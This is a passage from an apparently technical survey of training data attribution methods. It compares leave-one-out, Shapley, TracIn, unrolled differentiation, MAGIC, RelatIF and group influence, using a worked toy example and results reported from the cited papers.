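The scores add up to the whole prediction of 2, unlike the leave-one-out scores. However, A1 gets all the credit for w₁ only because it came first. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that the ideal scores of identical examples can differ by several orders of magnitude within one run, even though their expected scores are equal.

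The definition also assumes that each step depends only on the current parameters and the current example. Many optimisers add momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. With a momentum of 0.9, the step on A2 would push w₁ from 1 to 1.9, even though A2's gradient is zero at that point. Ideal TracIn would credit A2 with a rise of 0.9 that came from A1's gradient.

### From loss changes to gradient products

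Computing the ideal score means measuring the query's loss before and after every step, so the query has to be known before training starts. A linear approximation turns each change into a product of two gradients. When the parameters move a short distance, the query's loss changes by roughly its gradient times the movement. A step of size η on example i moves the parameters by −η∇Lᵢ(θₜ), so

L_q(θₜ) − L_q(θₜ₊₁) ≈ η ∇L_q(θₜ) · ∇Lᵢ(θₜ).

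Adding this up over the steps that used example i gives the score that Garima and colleagues call TracIn. The score is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions, so a step that lowers the loss on the training example also lowers it on the query.

The approximation is exact for the prediction in the running example, which is a linear function of the weights, but not for a loss. If the query's desired output is 2, its loss falls from 2 to 0.5 at the step on A1 and from 0.5 to 0 at the step on B. The ideal scores are therefore 1.5 and 0.5, but the gradient products are 2 and 1, which add up to 3 even though the loss fell by only 2. The step size of 1 used here is unusually large, and the error shrinks with the square of the step size. With a step size of 0.1, the first step on A1 lowers the loss by 0.195, and the gradient product is 0.2.

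For a network trained on MNIST, Garima and colleagues compared the estimated and actual changes at individual steps for 100 test images and found a correlation of 0.978. The approximation evidently ranks steps well by their effect. But the correlation would be just as high if every estimate were too large by the same factor, and then the scores would no longer add up to the total.

### Batches and checkpoints

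Practical training uses a batch of examples at each step. Garima and colleagues say that the ideal definition can't handle batches, because there is no obvious way to divide the change in loss among the members. The gradient form can, because the batch's gradient is the average of its members' gradients. In a batch of b examples, each member gets

(η/b) ∇L_q(θₜ) · ∇Lᵢ(θₜ).

The cost is that the formula treats the members' effects as separate, so it misses any interaction between them within the step.

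The batch version gives the three copies of A equal credit when they are in the same batch. The earlier run used all four examples in every step, a step size of 0.1 and summed losses (so there is no division by b). Each example therefore gets 0.1 at the first step. As training continues, each copy's total approaches 1/3 and B's approaches 1.

Even this version requires the parameters from every step. The checkpoint version, TracInCP, uses only a few saved copies of the parameters, and at each one it computes the gradient product for every training example, whether or not a nearby batch included it:

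TracInCP score = sum of ηₖ ∇L_q(θₖ) · ∇Lᵢ(θₖ) over the checkpoints k.

The checkpoint version approximates the full TracIn score if training visits each example once between checkpoints, with a constant step size, and if the gradients at the checkpoint resemble those at the actual visit. The scores add up only roughly to the total change, but identical examples always get identical scores. Garima and colleagues suggest that ignoring the order of examples in one particular run in a sense improves on the ideal definition, and Hammoudeh and Lowd agree that it brings the scores closer to expected influence.

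The choice of checkpoints is now part of the definition. In the running example, a checkpoint at the end of training adds nothing to any score, because all the gradients are zero. At the starting point, all four gradient products are equal, but after two steps of the earlier run, when the weights are (0.51, 0.19), B's is 0.81 and each copy's is 0.49. Garima and colleagues recommend checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily, and on MNIST a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full TracIn scores better than the last one did. Wang and colleagues object that the results depend heavily on the choice of checkpoints. They also criticise the common practice of using only the last layer's gradients to save memory, because it can distort the scores.

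Another difficulty is that a gradient product can be large because the gradients point the same way or because one of them is long. Misclassified examples have long gradients, so they tend to score highly for many unrelated queries, and Garima and colleagues removed them from some of their lists to make the patterns clearer. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe a variant that divides every gradient by its length. It ranks examples more informatively for individual queries, but its scores are no longer shares of the change in loss, because gradient length affects how far a step moves the model.

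### Scores for examples outside the training set

The checkpoint formula does not require example i to have been in the training set. Suppose a new example C has input (1, 1) and desired output 0, and the checkpoint has weights (0.51, 0.19), so the model predicts 0.70 for C. A step of size 0.1 on C would lower both weights by 0.07 and the query prediction by 0.14, so C's score is −0.14. But C was never used in training, so it had no effect on the model and cannot be deleted from the training set.

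Garima and colleagues accept that scores for examples outside the training set describe hypothetical visits at the checkpoints. Scores for examples in the training set must then be read the same way, because the calculation is the same. Whether a score also describes what an example actually did depends on when and how often training used it. A writer who finds that her article has a high checkpoint score for a chatbot's answer therefore cannot conclude that the developer trained on the article.

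If the final model is the only checkpoint, the TracIn score reduces to the plain gradient product that Wei and colleagues derived as an approximation to further training. So the checkpoint version is closer than the ideal version to their notion of sensitivity, although it measures sensitivity at several stages of training instead of only at the end.

### Training order and the Shapley value

In the one-pass run, the order of the examples determined which copy of A got the credit. Averaging the credit over all 24 orders gives 1/3 to each copy of A and 1 to B, matching their Shapley values.

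With a step size of 1, one step on any copy of A sets w₁ to 1, and one step on B sets w₂ to 1. So after every step, the model matches one trained to completion on the examples seen so far. The change in the prediction at each step is the new example's marginal contribution to the set of earlier examples, and an example's Shapley value is the average of its contributions over all orders.

Ordinary training takes more than one step to learn fully from an example. With a step size of 0.1, a single pass raises w₁ by 0.1 at the first copy, 0.09 at the second and 0.081 at the third. Averaged over all orders, each copy gets about 0.09 and B gets 0.1, so a redundant copy gets nearly as much credit as the only example of its kind. With more passes, the averages in this dataset approach 1/3 and 1. But after the first pass, the model has already been trained on every example, so later steps no longer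 measure what an example adds to a set that lacks it. The averages are still correct here because the copies are interchangeable and B is the only example that affects its weight.

Most examples share weights with others, so a step on a new example can undo part of what the model learned from an old one. Suppose training takes a step of size 1 on A1 and then another on an example with input (0.6, 0.8) and desired output 1. The second step moves the weights from (1, 0) to (1.24, 0.32), and the model now predicts 1.24 for A1 instead of 1. A model trained to completion on both examples would have weights of (1, 0.5). The change at the second step is therefore not the marginal contribution used in the Shapley formula.

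### In-Run Data Shapley

Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by applying the Shapley formula to each step separately. The players at step t are the examples in the batch. For any subset S of the batch, v(S) is how much the query's loss would have fallen if the step had started from the actual parameters θₜ and used only S. Examples outside the batch get zero for that step. An example's In-Run Data Shapley score is the sum of its Shapley values over all the steps. Each step's values add up to the fall in loss at that step, so the scores add up to the total fall in loss.

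Each term in the summed v starts from parameters produced by training on all the data. A run that used only a subset would have different parameters after the first step. It is therefore misleading to interpret the sum, as Wang and colleagues do, as the change in loss over the whole run if training had used only that subset.

Computing the Shapley value of every step exactly would mean trying every subset of every batch. The linear approximation avoids this by treating the fall in loss from a step on S as the sum of η∇L_q · ∇Lᵢ over the members of S, with the averaging over the batch absorbed into η. Each example then adds the same amount whichever other examples are present, so its average marginal contribution is that amount. The first-order version of In-Run Data Shapley is therefore the batch version of TracIn.

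The link with the Shapley axioms gives TracIn less support than it may seem to, because the uniqueness of the Shapley value doesn't matter at this level of approximation. When an example contributes the same amount to every subset, the weights on the subsets make no difference, so Banzhaf values and leave-one-out influence within a single step would also equal the gradient product.

A second-order version adds a term for interactions, reducing an example's score by

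(η²/2) ∇Lᵢᵀ H_q × (sum of the batch's gradients),

where H_q is the Hessian of the loss on the query, not of the training loss. Wang and colleagues say that this term spreads credit among copies of an example and so rewards uniqueness. The running example suggests a more limited effect. With a desired output of 2 for the query, the first step of the full-batch run lowers the query's loss by 0.72. The first-order scores are 0.2 for each of the four examples, a total of 0.8, and the second-order scores are 0.18 each, which gives the right total. But B loses exactly as much as the copies do, because the query's loss depends only on the sum of the two weights. The correction accounts for overlap in what the examples do to the query during one step. The copies fall behind B only in later steps, as w₁ approaches its final value sooner than w₂ and their gradients shrink.

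The method is attractive for large models because it takes relatively little extra computation. A training step already computes each layer's inputs and output gradients, which are enough to calculate every gradient product in the batch without storing a separate gradient for each example. Wang and colleagues used this to score data while training GPT-2 on the Pile, a large collection of text. First-order scores added almost nothing to the training time, and second-order scores roughly doubled it. The relative error in estimating each step's change in loss was generally below 10 per cent for first-order scores and below 4 per cent for second-order scores.

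The step-by-step scores also show when each kind of data mattered, which a score computed from the finished model alone could not. For a query text about mathematics, general web pages had a positive influence in the first few steps, then a negative one, and finally almost none. Wang and colleagues suggest that such pages teach basic grammar and common knowledge early on.

In another test, about 16 per cent of the training texts had negative scores, and a model retrained without them reached a given test loss in about 25 per cent fewer steps. This is good evidence that the scores help with choosing data, but weaker evidence that they are fair shares of credit, because removing texts with negative influence-function scores also sped up training, though by slightly less.

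### Following a deletion through the run

A TracIn score measures only the effect of the step itself, not its consequences in later steps. If we skip the step on A1 in the one-pass run, the step on A2 raises w₁ from 0 to 1 instead, and the final prediction is still 2. *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019) introduced a method, now known as SGD-influence, that retraces the same training steps but estimates the effect of leaving an example out.

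The calculation follows a small difference between two runs.

1. A step on example i moves the parameters by −η∇Lᵢ(θₜ). A run that skips the example lacks this movement.
2. If two runs differ by a small amount d before a later step s, their gradients at that step differ by about Hₛd, where Hₛ is the Hessian of the loss on that step's batch. After the step, the runs differ by (I − ηHₛ)d.
3. Repeating this for every remaining step gives the difference between the final parameters. Multiplying by the gradient of the final prediction gives the effect on the query.

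In the one-pass run, the loss on A2 has a Hessian of 1 along w₁, so the step on A2 multiplies A1's movement by 1 − 1 = 0, and A1 scores 0. A2 and A3 also score 0 because their gradients were zero, and B scores 1. These scores equal leave-one-out influence, whereas TracIn gave 1, 0, 0, 1 for the same run.

When training uses an example many times, unrolled differentiation adds up the effects of skipping it at each step. The next table compares this sum with TracIn and with actual deletion for the full-batch run with a step size of 0.1.

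| Training steps | Example | TracIn | Unrolled differentiation | Actual deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Each copy of A | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 2 | B | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 10 | Each copy of A | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 10 | B | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| 50 | Each copy of A | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 50 | B | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.99 |

Differentiation stays much closer to deletion than TracIn does for the copies, but it fails for B in long runs. It correctly predicts that skipping B at one step out of fifty hardly matters, because the later steps on B compensate. However, skipping B at all fifty steps leaves w₂ at zero, and the fifty small effects do not add up to that change. Influence functions made the same error on B, and following the whole run does not fix it. TracIn matches the effect of deleting B here only because no other example moves w₂.

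### HyDRA and the missing Hessian

Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *HYDRA*, also differentiate through training to estimate the effect of deletion. They track h, the rate at which the parameters change with example i's weight in the loss. In full-batch training it follows

hₜ₊₁ = hₜ − η(Hₜhₜ + λhₜ + ∇Lᵢ(θₜ)),

where λ is the strength of weight decay. The product Hₜhₜ is slow to compute, so they also propose a fast version that sets the Hessian to zero. In their experiment this cut the running time by a factor of 971.

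Hammoudeh and Lowd show how close the fast version comes to TracIn. Without weight decay, h simply accumulates the example's gradients, and the two scores are

- **Simplified HyDRA:** sum of (η/b) ∇L_q(θ_T) · ∇Lᵢ(θₜ)
- **TracIn:** sum of (η/b) ∇L_q(θₜ) · ∇Lᵢ(θₜ)

over the steps that used example i, where θ_T is the final set of parameters. The only difference is that simplified HyDRA uses the query's gradient at the end of training throughout, while TracIn uses its gradient at each step. For the prediction in the running example, the query's gradient is always (1, 1), so the two methods give the same scores. For the loss with a desired output of 2, they differ completely. The fully trained model fits the query, so the final gradient is zero and simplified HyDRA gives every example zero, while the TracIn scores stay positive.

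The resemblance is a problem because HyDRA aims to estimate the effect of deletion. Simplified HyDRA gives each copy of A a score of 1/3 for the prediction, but deleting one copy has no effect. The Hessian accounts for how later steps on the other copies cancel the first copy's contribution. Chen and colleagues prove that the error from dropping the Hessian is bounded, and they report a high correlation between the simplified and full versions. However, their bound is proportional to 1/λ, so it offers no guarantee when the weight decay λ is zero, which is exactly when simplified HyDRA coincides with TracIn.

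### SOURCE and MAGIC

Full unrolling has to store or recompute the parameters at every step. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, propose a compromise called SOURCE, which divides the run into a few segments and needed only six checkpoints in their experiments. SOURCE assumes that the distributions of the gradients and the curvature stay fixed within each segment. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) adds that it assumes the gradients and curvature are independent of each other. Under these assumptions, the product of the many (I − ηH) factors in a segment reduces to a formula much like an influence function.

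When training follows a fixed objective to convergence, SOURCE gives approximately the same scores as influence functions. It has an advantage when training stops early or has several stages, such as pretraining followed by fine-tuning. Influence functions cannot represent the stage at which an example appeared, and they assume that the final parameters are optimal for the data from every stage, although a fine-tuned model may have forgotten some of what it learned earlier. Bae and colleagues found that SOURCE predicted the effects of removing groups of examples better than earlier methods did, especially in these settings.

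MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom's method for single-model attribution, avoids such approximations. It works backwards through the actual run, including the optimiser's internal state, and computes the exact derivative of the output with respect to every example's weight. To save memory, it recomputes intermediate states instead of storing them all.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random sets of training examples, retraining with the same starting weights and data order, and comparing the actual losses with predictions made by adding up the scores. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, with 1 per cent of the data removed, the average rank correlation was 0.96, against about 0.25 for earlier methods. For the language model Gemma-2B, fine-tuned on instructions, it was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than chance. MAGIC's predictions were also roughly the right size,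 unlike those of the earlier methods.

These predictions of retraining are much more accurate than those of any other method in this section, and they show that a derivative can predict the effect of small deletions in a large network very well. Part of the gap may arise because the earlier methods estimate an average over training runs, while the test used a single fixed run. For CIFAR-10, the test also removed hundreds of random images at a time, so a few examples like B, for which the derivative is badly wrong, would have little effect on the total. Accuracy declined as the removed share grew towards 20 per cent, as expected of a linear approximation.

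Each query needs its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. One query on CIFAR-10 took about 15 minutes on a single processor, less than the earlier methods needed, but the total time grows in proportion to the number of queries. A simple way to meet MAGIC's smoothness requirement is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but the scores then leave out whatever the model learned in those steps.

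### Where the errors come from

The other methods that follow a deletion through training are less exact. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures the sources of error in estimating the effect of leaving an example out of one particular step, with everything else in the run unchanged. It separates errors that arise because the formula describes a different training procedure from the real one, errors from the linear approximation, and numerical errors such as rounding, which were comparatively small.

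The largest mismatch in procedure was the optimiser. SGD-influence assumes plain stochastic gradient descent, but developers usually train modern models with AdamW, which sets the size of each parameter's step using running averages of past gradients and of their squares. Leaving out an example also changes these averages, which alters later steps in ways the SGD formula doesn't account for. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW and compared both versions with retraining. The table gives the rank correlations at the highest and lowest learning rates they tried for each model.

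| Model and data | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

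Matching the optimiser raised the correlation in every case. The largest relative improvement was sixfold, for the convolutional network, but the resulting correlation was only 0.09, so the correction does not make the scores reliable when the learning rate is high.

Most of the remaining error came from the linear approximation. This error grew with the learning rate, because larger steps carry the parameters further from the point where the approximation holds, and with the number of steps left in the run, because each step adds error. Near the end of training, the AdamW formula ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested on MNIST. Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that estimates the size of the error for each example without retraining. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true error, high enough for users to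 tell which scores to distrust.

These correlations do not measure how well the methods predict the effect of deleting an example from the whole run. In the running example, the estimates for skipping B at any one step are exact, but the estimate for deleting B entirely is 0.03 instead of 0.99. The results are also hard to compare with MAGIC's, because these tests left single examples out of single steps, while MAGIC's removed random sets of examples from all of training.

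Deng and colleagues then used the scores to select data during training, and varied the horizon, which is the number of steps ahead over which a score estimates an example's effect. A horizon of only the current step gives a score like TracIn's gradient product, adjusted for the optimiser, while one that extends to the end of training gives the estimated effect of leaving the example out. On MNIST, the best of the horizons they tried was 5 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001. A longer horizon captures more of an example's eventual effect but accumulates more error, so even a developer who cares about the final model may do better with a horizon that stops well before the end of training.

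## Cases in which the definitions give different answers

For the four-example dataset, where training raises the query prediction from 0 to 2, the five definitions give these scores.

| Definition | Each copy of A | B | Sum of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/3 | 1 | 2 |
| Banzhaf value | 1/4 | 1 | 1.75 |
| Influence function | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TracIn, all four examples in every step | 1/3 | 1 | 2 |
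| TracIn, one pass, one example per step | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 |

These numbers contain no estimation error, so a better estimator would not bring them together.

The definitions can also rank the examples differently. No row puts a copy of A above B, but different labels can reverse that order. Suppose the desired output is 3 for the copies of A and 0.9 for B, so that the trained model predicts 3.9. Leave-one-out influence is then 0 for each copy and 0.9 for B. The Banzhaf values are 0.75 and 0.9, and the Shapley values are 1 and 0.9. Of these three definitions, only the Shapley value ranks a copy of A above B. TracIn agrees with the Shapley value when every step uses all the examples. In the one-pass run, TracIn gives 3 to the first copy and 0 to the other two, so it ranks the first copy above B and the other two below B, even though all three copies are identical.

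The order changes because a copy's share of the three copies' joint effect depends on the definition. It is 0 under leave-one-out, 1/4 under Banzhaf and 1/3 under Shapley. The gap between the Shapley and Banzhaf values widens with more copies. With ten, each copy's Shapley value would be 1/10 of the joint effect and its Banzhaf value 1/512, so the ten Banzhaf values would add up to about 2 per cent of the joint effect.

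### Redundant examples

The definitions give different answers when the training set contains three copies of the same example. Leave-one-out influence measures the effect of removing one copy while the other two stay in the training set. The Shapley and Banzhaf values also use training sets that leave out both of the others. TracIn assigns influence to each copy that had a nonzero gradient when training used it.

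Garima and colleagues argue that deletion is the "inferior" comparison when a dataset contains copies or near copies, because deleting one will probably change nothing even though together they matter. *Integrated Influence* (2025) similarly calls deletion-based scores biased, because deleting an example removes only the information unique to it and not the information it shares with other examples.

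The reply is that zero is correct because no single copy was needed. If the owner of A1 withdraws it and the developer retrains, anyone who took A1's Shapley value of 1/3 as a forecast would wrongly expect the prediction to drop. The zero scores are biased only if the target quantity was meant to include shared information. Garima and colleagues are right that three zeros leave out the copies' joint effect, but their ideal score doesn't fully solve the problem, since it also gives two of the copies zero in the one-pass run.

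### Examples that are useful only together

Suppose that the measured behaviour is 1 if three examples are all in the training data and 0 if any one of them is missing. Each example then has a leave-one-out influence of 1, for a total of 3. Each has a Shapley value of 1/3 and a Banzhaf value of 1/4.

We can extend the comparison to the gradient-based scores with a simple model. Its output is the product of three weights that start at zero, and each example trains one of the weights to 1.

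| Definition | Three redundant copies | Three jointly necessary examples |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 each | 1 each |
| Shapley value | 1/3 each | 1/3 each |
| Banzhaf value | 1/4 each | 1/4 each |
| Influence function | 0 each | 0 each |
| TracIn, all examples in every step | 1/3 each | about 1/3 each |
| TracIn, one pass, one example per step | 1 for the first used | 1 for the last used |

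Only leave-one-out influence and the one-pass version of TracIn distinguish redundant copies from necessary examples. A redundant copy contributes only when the other two are absent, and a necessary example only when they are present. The Shapley and Banzhaf values give these two cases equal weight, so a Shapley value of 1/3 doesn't show whether deleting the example would do nothing or remove the whole effect.

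Hammoudeh and Lowd describe the Shapley interaction index, which scores pairs of examples and can distinguish the redundant copies from the necessary examples. It compares what two examples contribute jointly with what they contribute separately, averaged over subsets of the remaining data. The index is −1/2 for any two of the redundant copies and +1/2 for any two of the necessary examples.

Both patterns occur in a task that Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) designed for *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*. For each query, a small transformer must apply three relations in a row, such as adding 4, then 7, then 3. Groups of training data that teach the same relation can replace one another, while groups that teach different relations are useful only together. The team trained transformers from scratch on subsets of 24 such groups and tried to predict the results for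 other subsets. A linear datamodel, which gives each group a fixed contribution, predicted these results poorly. A model that allowed for interactions between groups cut the prediction error by 89 per cent, using about 1,000 of the nearly 17 million possible subsets.

That task was built to contain strong interactions. For a language model fine-tuned on factual associations, the linear datamodel explained 58 per cent of the variation between subsets and the best interaction model explained 67 per cent. Fixed contributions were a much better approximation there, though still incomplete.

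### Examples the model already fits

A gradient-based score can also miss an important example because the model fits it well. The gradient of an example's loss is the rate at which the loss changes with the model's output, multiplied by the rate at which the output changes with the parameters. For the squared loss, the first factor is the prediction error. For a standard two-class classifier, it is the predicted probability minus the label, so its size is 0.01 when the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, and 0.99 when that probability is 0.01. The first factor therefore gives the misclassified example 99 times the weight of the well-fitted one, regardless of what the two examples contain.

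Hammoudeh and Lowd named this effect the low-loss penalty in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022). The penalty also applies to the query. When the measured behaviour is the query's loss, training steps at which that loss is already low add little to a TracIn score.

A model can have a low loss on an example only because it trained on that example, as with the photographs that Feldman and Zhang found to be memorised. Retraining without such a photograph shows how much the model depended on it, but the gradient at the final weights may not, because the model already fits the photograph.

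The same factor explains why misclassified examples score highly for so many unrelated queries under both influence functions and TracIn. In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) trained a network on CIFAR-10 and used influence functions to find the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test images. Only 4,869 different images filled the 50,000 places on these lists. The model gave them an average probability of 0.511, so it had trouble fitting many of them.

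Barshan and colleagues proposed limiting how far the model may change. Among all reweightings that move the parameters by no more than a fixed distance, they look for the one that most affects the query's loss. The answer is the example with the largest value of

|influence-function score| / |H⁻¹∇Lᵢ|.

A second version instead limits the expected change in the model's losses. It divides the example's influence by the square root of its self-influence, which is its influence on its own loss. The RelatIF lists for the same test images contained 26,430 different images, with an average probability of 0.928.

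Hammoudeh and Lowd's remedy, renormalised influence, divides by gradient length, as they also did with TracIn. For influence functions, this takes less computation than RelatIF, which needs a separate inverse-Hessian calculation for every training example.

In the running example, the gradients after fifty steps are tiny but not yet zero, and the two remedies give different results. Up to a common scale factor, the renormalised influence function gives each copy of A a score of 1/3 and B a score of 1, while the first version of RelatIF gives all four examples the same score. The renormalised scores happen to match the Shapley values, but they would still be 1/3 and 1 if the labels were 3 and 0.9, because dividing by the gradient's length discards how much the model could learn from each example. At the exact minimum, both remedies would divide zero by zero.

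RelatIF and renormalisation are therefore better understood as new target quantities than as more accurate estimates of the effect of deletion. Barshan and colleagues deleted the top-ranked training image for each of 100 test digits and retrained. Deleting RelatIF's top-ranked images changed the parameters about a tenth as much as deleting those chosen by influence functions, as the limit is designed to ensure. They recommend RelatIF for explaining a prediction to a user, but accept that an engineer debugging a model may prefer to see the high-loss examples.

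### Examples that mattered early in training

An example that affected the model mostly early in training may get a score near zero from a method that uses only the final model. That score is sometimes wrong. The model learned w₂ from B, and the final model still depends on w₂, although B's gradient has vanished.

In other cases, later training has overwritten what the model learned from an earlier example. Suppose a model trains first on an example E, with input (1, 0) and desired output 5, and then on an example L, with the same input and desired output 1. With one step of size 1 on each, the query prediction rises from 0 to 5 and then falls to 1.

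| Definition | E (early) | L (late) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 5 | −4 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| Shapley value | 2.5 | −1.5 | 1 |

TracIn counts the effect E had when the model trained on it, while leave-one-out influence compares only finished models, in which E has no remaining effect. The Shapley value is in between because it also counts the training set that contains only E, where the prediction stays at 5. A developer trying to explain why the model behaved oddly halfway through training needs to know about the prediction of 5, but it is irrelevant to how deleting E would change the finished model.

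The choice of checkpoint can change which examples seem important. Garima and colleagues gave a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels and ranked all the images by self-influence at individual checkpoints. The top tenth of the ranking contained more mislabelled deer and frogs at the 30th checkpoint, and more mislabelled trucks at the 150th. The researchers think this is because the network learns different classes at different times.

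Measuring influence over the whole training run doesn't remove the low-loss penalty. In a small experiment with planted handwritten zeros, Hammoudeh and Lowd found that TracIn scored the zeros used early in a pass through the data much higher than those used later, although all of them had similar influence. The checkpoint version of TracIn did considerably better.

### Groups whose effect exceeds the sum of their members' scores

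Most methods score a group of training examples by adding up its members' scores. *STRIDE* (2026) notes that gradient-based methods and methods based on similarity between a model's internal representations implicitly assume that effects add. This assumption fails when examples are redundant or jointly necessary, with errors in opposite directions.

The main evidence on real data comes from Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*. They trained logistic regression models on five datasets and built 1,700 groups for each dataset, each containing between 0.25 and 25 per cent of the training data. Most groups were chosen so that their members had something in common, such as a feature value or similar gradients. Retraining without a group usually had a larger effect than the sum of its members' influence-function scores, except when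 removing the group lowered the query's loss. The sums still ranked the groups well, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99.

Hammoudeh and Lowd cite this work for the claim that a coherent group's true influence generally exceeds the sum of its members' true influences. But Koh and colleagues summed estimated influences, and that sum can fall short of the group's true influence for two reasons. The running example with a penalty of λ = 1/4 shows both. The influence-function estimates for the three copies of A add up to 0.1875, their true leave-one-out effects add up to 0.25, and deleting all three lowers the prediction by 0.75. The difference between 0.1875 and 0.25 comes from error in the individual estimates, and the much larger difference between 0.25 and 0.75 comes from redundancy.

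Redundancy probably also explains most of the shortfall in some of the real datasets. One has 20,000 hospital records and only 127 features, so the average leverage is below 0.01 and the estimates for single records should be close to the true values. The argument is weaker for another, which has 4,137 emails and 3,289 features.

For k copies of one example, Koh and colleagues derive a correction. It multiplies the summed estimate by

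1 / (1 − kh),

where h is the leverage of a single copy, with the penalty counted as part of the curvature. It is exact for the squared loss. In the penalised example h is 1/4, so deleting all three copies multiplies 0.1875 by 4 and gives the true 0.75. The factor is largest when few other examples constrain the same weights. It can therefore differ greatly between groups, and Koh and colleagues built artificial datasets in which the summed scores ranked groups badly or even had the wrong sign. They could not fully explain why real datasets behaved so much better.

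The summed scores were also useful for naturally occurring groups. In a dataset of sentence pairs written by crowdworkers, the rank correlation between a worker's summed score and the actual effect of removing that worker's examples was 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the genre of the text. The number of examples a worker contributed did not predict the worker's score.

In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) add a term for each pair of examples in the group, based on the curvature of the measured behaviour. They show that two similar examples are redundant if their labels agree and complementary if they differ, since examples with different labels help the model find the boundary between the classes. On all six combinations of dataset and model they tried, their scores matched the results of retraining without a group better than summed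 scores did. But the correction covers only one source of interaction. In the running example, the prediction is a linear function of the weights and has no curvature, so the extra term is zero and the estimate for the three copies stays at 0.1875.

A group's summed score may be near zero because its members all have little effect or because they have large effects in opposite directions, as Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Groups Don't Move as One*. They distinguish these cases by the variance of the members' scores. In their comparison with the PBRF, the summed score tended to have larger errors for groups with higher variance.

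### Scoring a subset directly

Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, avoid adding scores altogether. They score a subset by how much more uncertain the prediction for the query becomes when that subset is missing. Since an ordinary network gives a single prediction without a measure of uncertainty, they approximate it with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that supplies a variance for each prediction. The score, which they call information loss, is

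½ ln(variance without the subset / variance with all the data).

In the running example, if each weight has a variance of 1 before training and the label noise also has a variance of 1, the variance of the query prediction is 0.75 with all the data.

| Subset withheld | Variance for the query | Information loss |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of A | 0.833 | 0.053 |
| All three copies of A | 1.5 | 0.347 |
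| B | 1.25 | 0.255 |

The three copies together score more than twice the sum of their separate scores, as expected for redundant examples. The calculation doesn't use the desired outputs, so changing them to 3 and 0.9, or mislabelling B, would leave every score the same. Information loss measures how much a subset helps to determine the prediction, not whether it pushed the prediction up or down. Tailor and colleagues note that for a single example it resembles RelatIF, but without a sign.

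They also propose information gain, which is how much uncertainty the subset would remove if the model trained on nothing else. It takes less computation and suits a search that adds one example at a time. B and a copy of A each have an information gain of 0.144, although B's information loss is almost five times as large. This approach therefore still leaves open whether to compare with all the other data or with none, the choice that separates leave-one-out influence from scores that favour small subsets.

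The two scores did well at different tasks. Tailor and colleagues planted wrongly labelled images in CIFAR-10, each with a small pattern in the corner, and used information loss to look for the images that caused the errors. Information loss found all of them, while an influence function with the EK-FAC approximation found 6 per cent. However, comparing the network's internal representations of the images found 98.5 per cent, so the task did not require a method that handles interactions.

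Choosing 500 images to train on was a better test, because redundant images take up places in a limited set. Models trained on images chosen by information gain reached 35.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 30.8 per cent for random images and 23.2 per cent for those with the highest influence-function scores. Much of the influence-function method's disadvantage came from choosing too many images of some classes, but it still did worse than information gain when every class had a quota.

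### When the definitions agree

All semivalues give an example the same score if its average marginal contribution is the same at every subset size. This is always true when the measured behaviour is additive, meaning that each example adds a fixed amount whatever else is present, as B does in the running example.

How nearly additive the effects are can depend on which behaviour is measured. Suppose ten examples each add 1 to the log-odds of the correct answer, which would be 0 without them. Deleting one example lowers the log-odds from 10 to 9, and deleting all ten lowers them to 0, so the effects add up exactly. But the probability of the correct answer falls by 0.00008 after one deletion and by 0.5 after all ten, which is more than 600 times the sum of the single effects. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (2022) proves more generally that a group's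 influence can be exponentially larger than the sum of its members' influences when a probability levels off near 1, but that individual scores represent the group adequately when the measured behaviour is a margin.

Additivity does not help influence functions, which give B a score of zero. They need a training loss that is strongly convex (it curves upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction) and smooth (its curvature changes gradually). Training then has a single end point, which moves smoothly as an example's weight falls to zero. Under these conditions, deleting one of n examples typically changes the prediction in proportion to 1/n, while the influence function's error shrinks in proportion to 1/n². Koh and colleagues bound one part of this error by a quantity that grows eightfold when the minimum curvature halves.

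TracIn matches the semivalues under a different condition, which is that the behaviour is a linear function of the weights and no two examples move the same weight. Each example's credit during training then equals the amount the behaviour would drop if the example were removed. B meets this condition, but the copies of A do not.

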